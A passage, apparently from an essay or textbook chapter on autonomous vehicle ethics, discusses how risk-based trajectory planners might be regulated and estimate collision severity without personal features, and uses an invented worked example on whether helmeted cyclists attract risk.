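Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a later book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom vehicles should save. The public needn't vote on every number, because a legislature could limit the risk a vehicle may impose on any one person and set a minimum weight for people outside the vehicle. Manufacturers could then choose the remaining numbers and disclose them. Geisslinger also suggests testing vehicles in scenarios where the principles disagree. In some of his simulations, the positions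 that two principles favoured after two seconds were more than ten metres apart. A regulator could use such scenarios to check a vehicle's behaviour even if its software contains no readable weights.

### Severity without personal features

The same collision is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 20-year-old. A planner that ignores age, as German and European rules on personal features require, will underestimate some people's risk and overestimate others'. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this inaccuracy, and their model uses mass, speed, angle, the area of impact and whether a person is inside a vehicle.

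These inputs still capture a large part of the difference in severity between road users such as a driver and a cyclist. The estimate for each person only has to be good enough to compare paths. If the planner overestimates a young pedestrian's risk by a third, the vehicle usually gives him more room than he needs. Underestimating an old person's risk is worse, but engineers can compensate by using a cautious value for all pedestrians.

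Personal features can still enter through the data. In the American crash records, impacts on the driver's side appeared more harmful than impacts on the other side only because the driver's seat is always occupied. The researchers corrected this by treating both sides alike. Similarly, estimating each pedestrian's weight from camera images would take physique into account, so the software should use one standard weight for everyone.

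### Whether a helmet attracts risk

In the earlier case of the two cyclists, a vehicle that had to hit one of them would cause fewer deaths by always choosing the one with the helmet. A milder form of the problem arises in ordinary driving. Suppose a vehicle passes between the two cyclists and its planner knows that a collision would have a severity of 0.2 for the one with a helmet and 0.4 for the other. The figures are invented and, apart from the severities, per million:

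| | Vehicle in the middle | Vehicle nearer the helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability, with helmet | 10 | 14 |
| Collision probability, without helmet | 10 | 7 |
| Risk, with helmet | 2 | 2.8 |
| Risk, without helmet | 4 | 2.8 |
| Total risk | 6 | 5.6 |

Minimising total risk moves the vehicle towards the cyclist with the helmet, and so does minimising the largest individual risk. The equality principle supports the move even more strongly, because the move makes the two risks identical. Combining the three principles therefore does not prevent it.

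The cyclist with the helmet would still be safer than without it, but she would lose part of its benefit. If neither cyclist wore a helmet, the vehicle would stay in the middle and each would have a risk of 4. Her helmet would reduce her risk to 2 if the vehicle stayed in the middle, but only to 2.8 if it moved towards her.

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues avoids this because helmets are not among its inputs. If it assigns both cyclists a severity of 0.3, it calculates a total risk of 6 for the middle and 6.3 for the other position, so it stays in the middle. The true total is then slightly higher, 6 instead of 5.6. The cyclist without a helmet could complain that the vehicle could have reduced her risk from 4 to 2.8. But it gives both cyclists equal room, and it could give her more only by putting the other cyclist at greater risk for wearing a helmet.

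It is easy to leave helmets out of a formula, but a planner that learns from camera images might learn to respond to them without being programmed to. Reviewers can check for this with the same kind of swap test as for men and women, measuring how much room the vehicle leaves a cyclist with and without a helmet.
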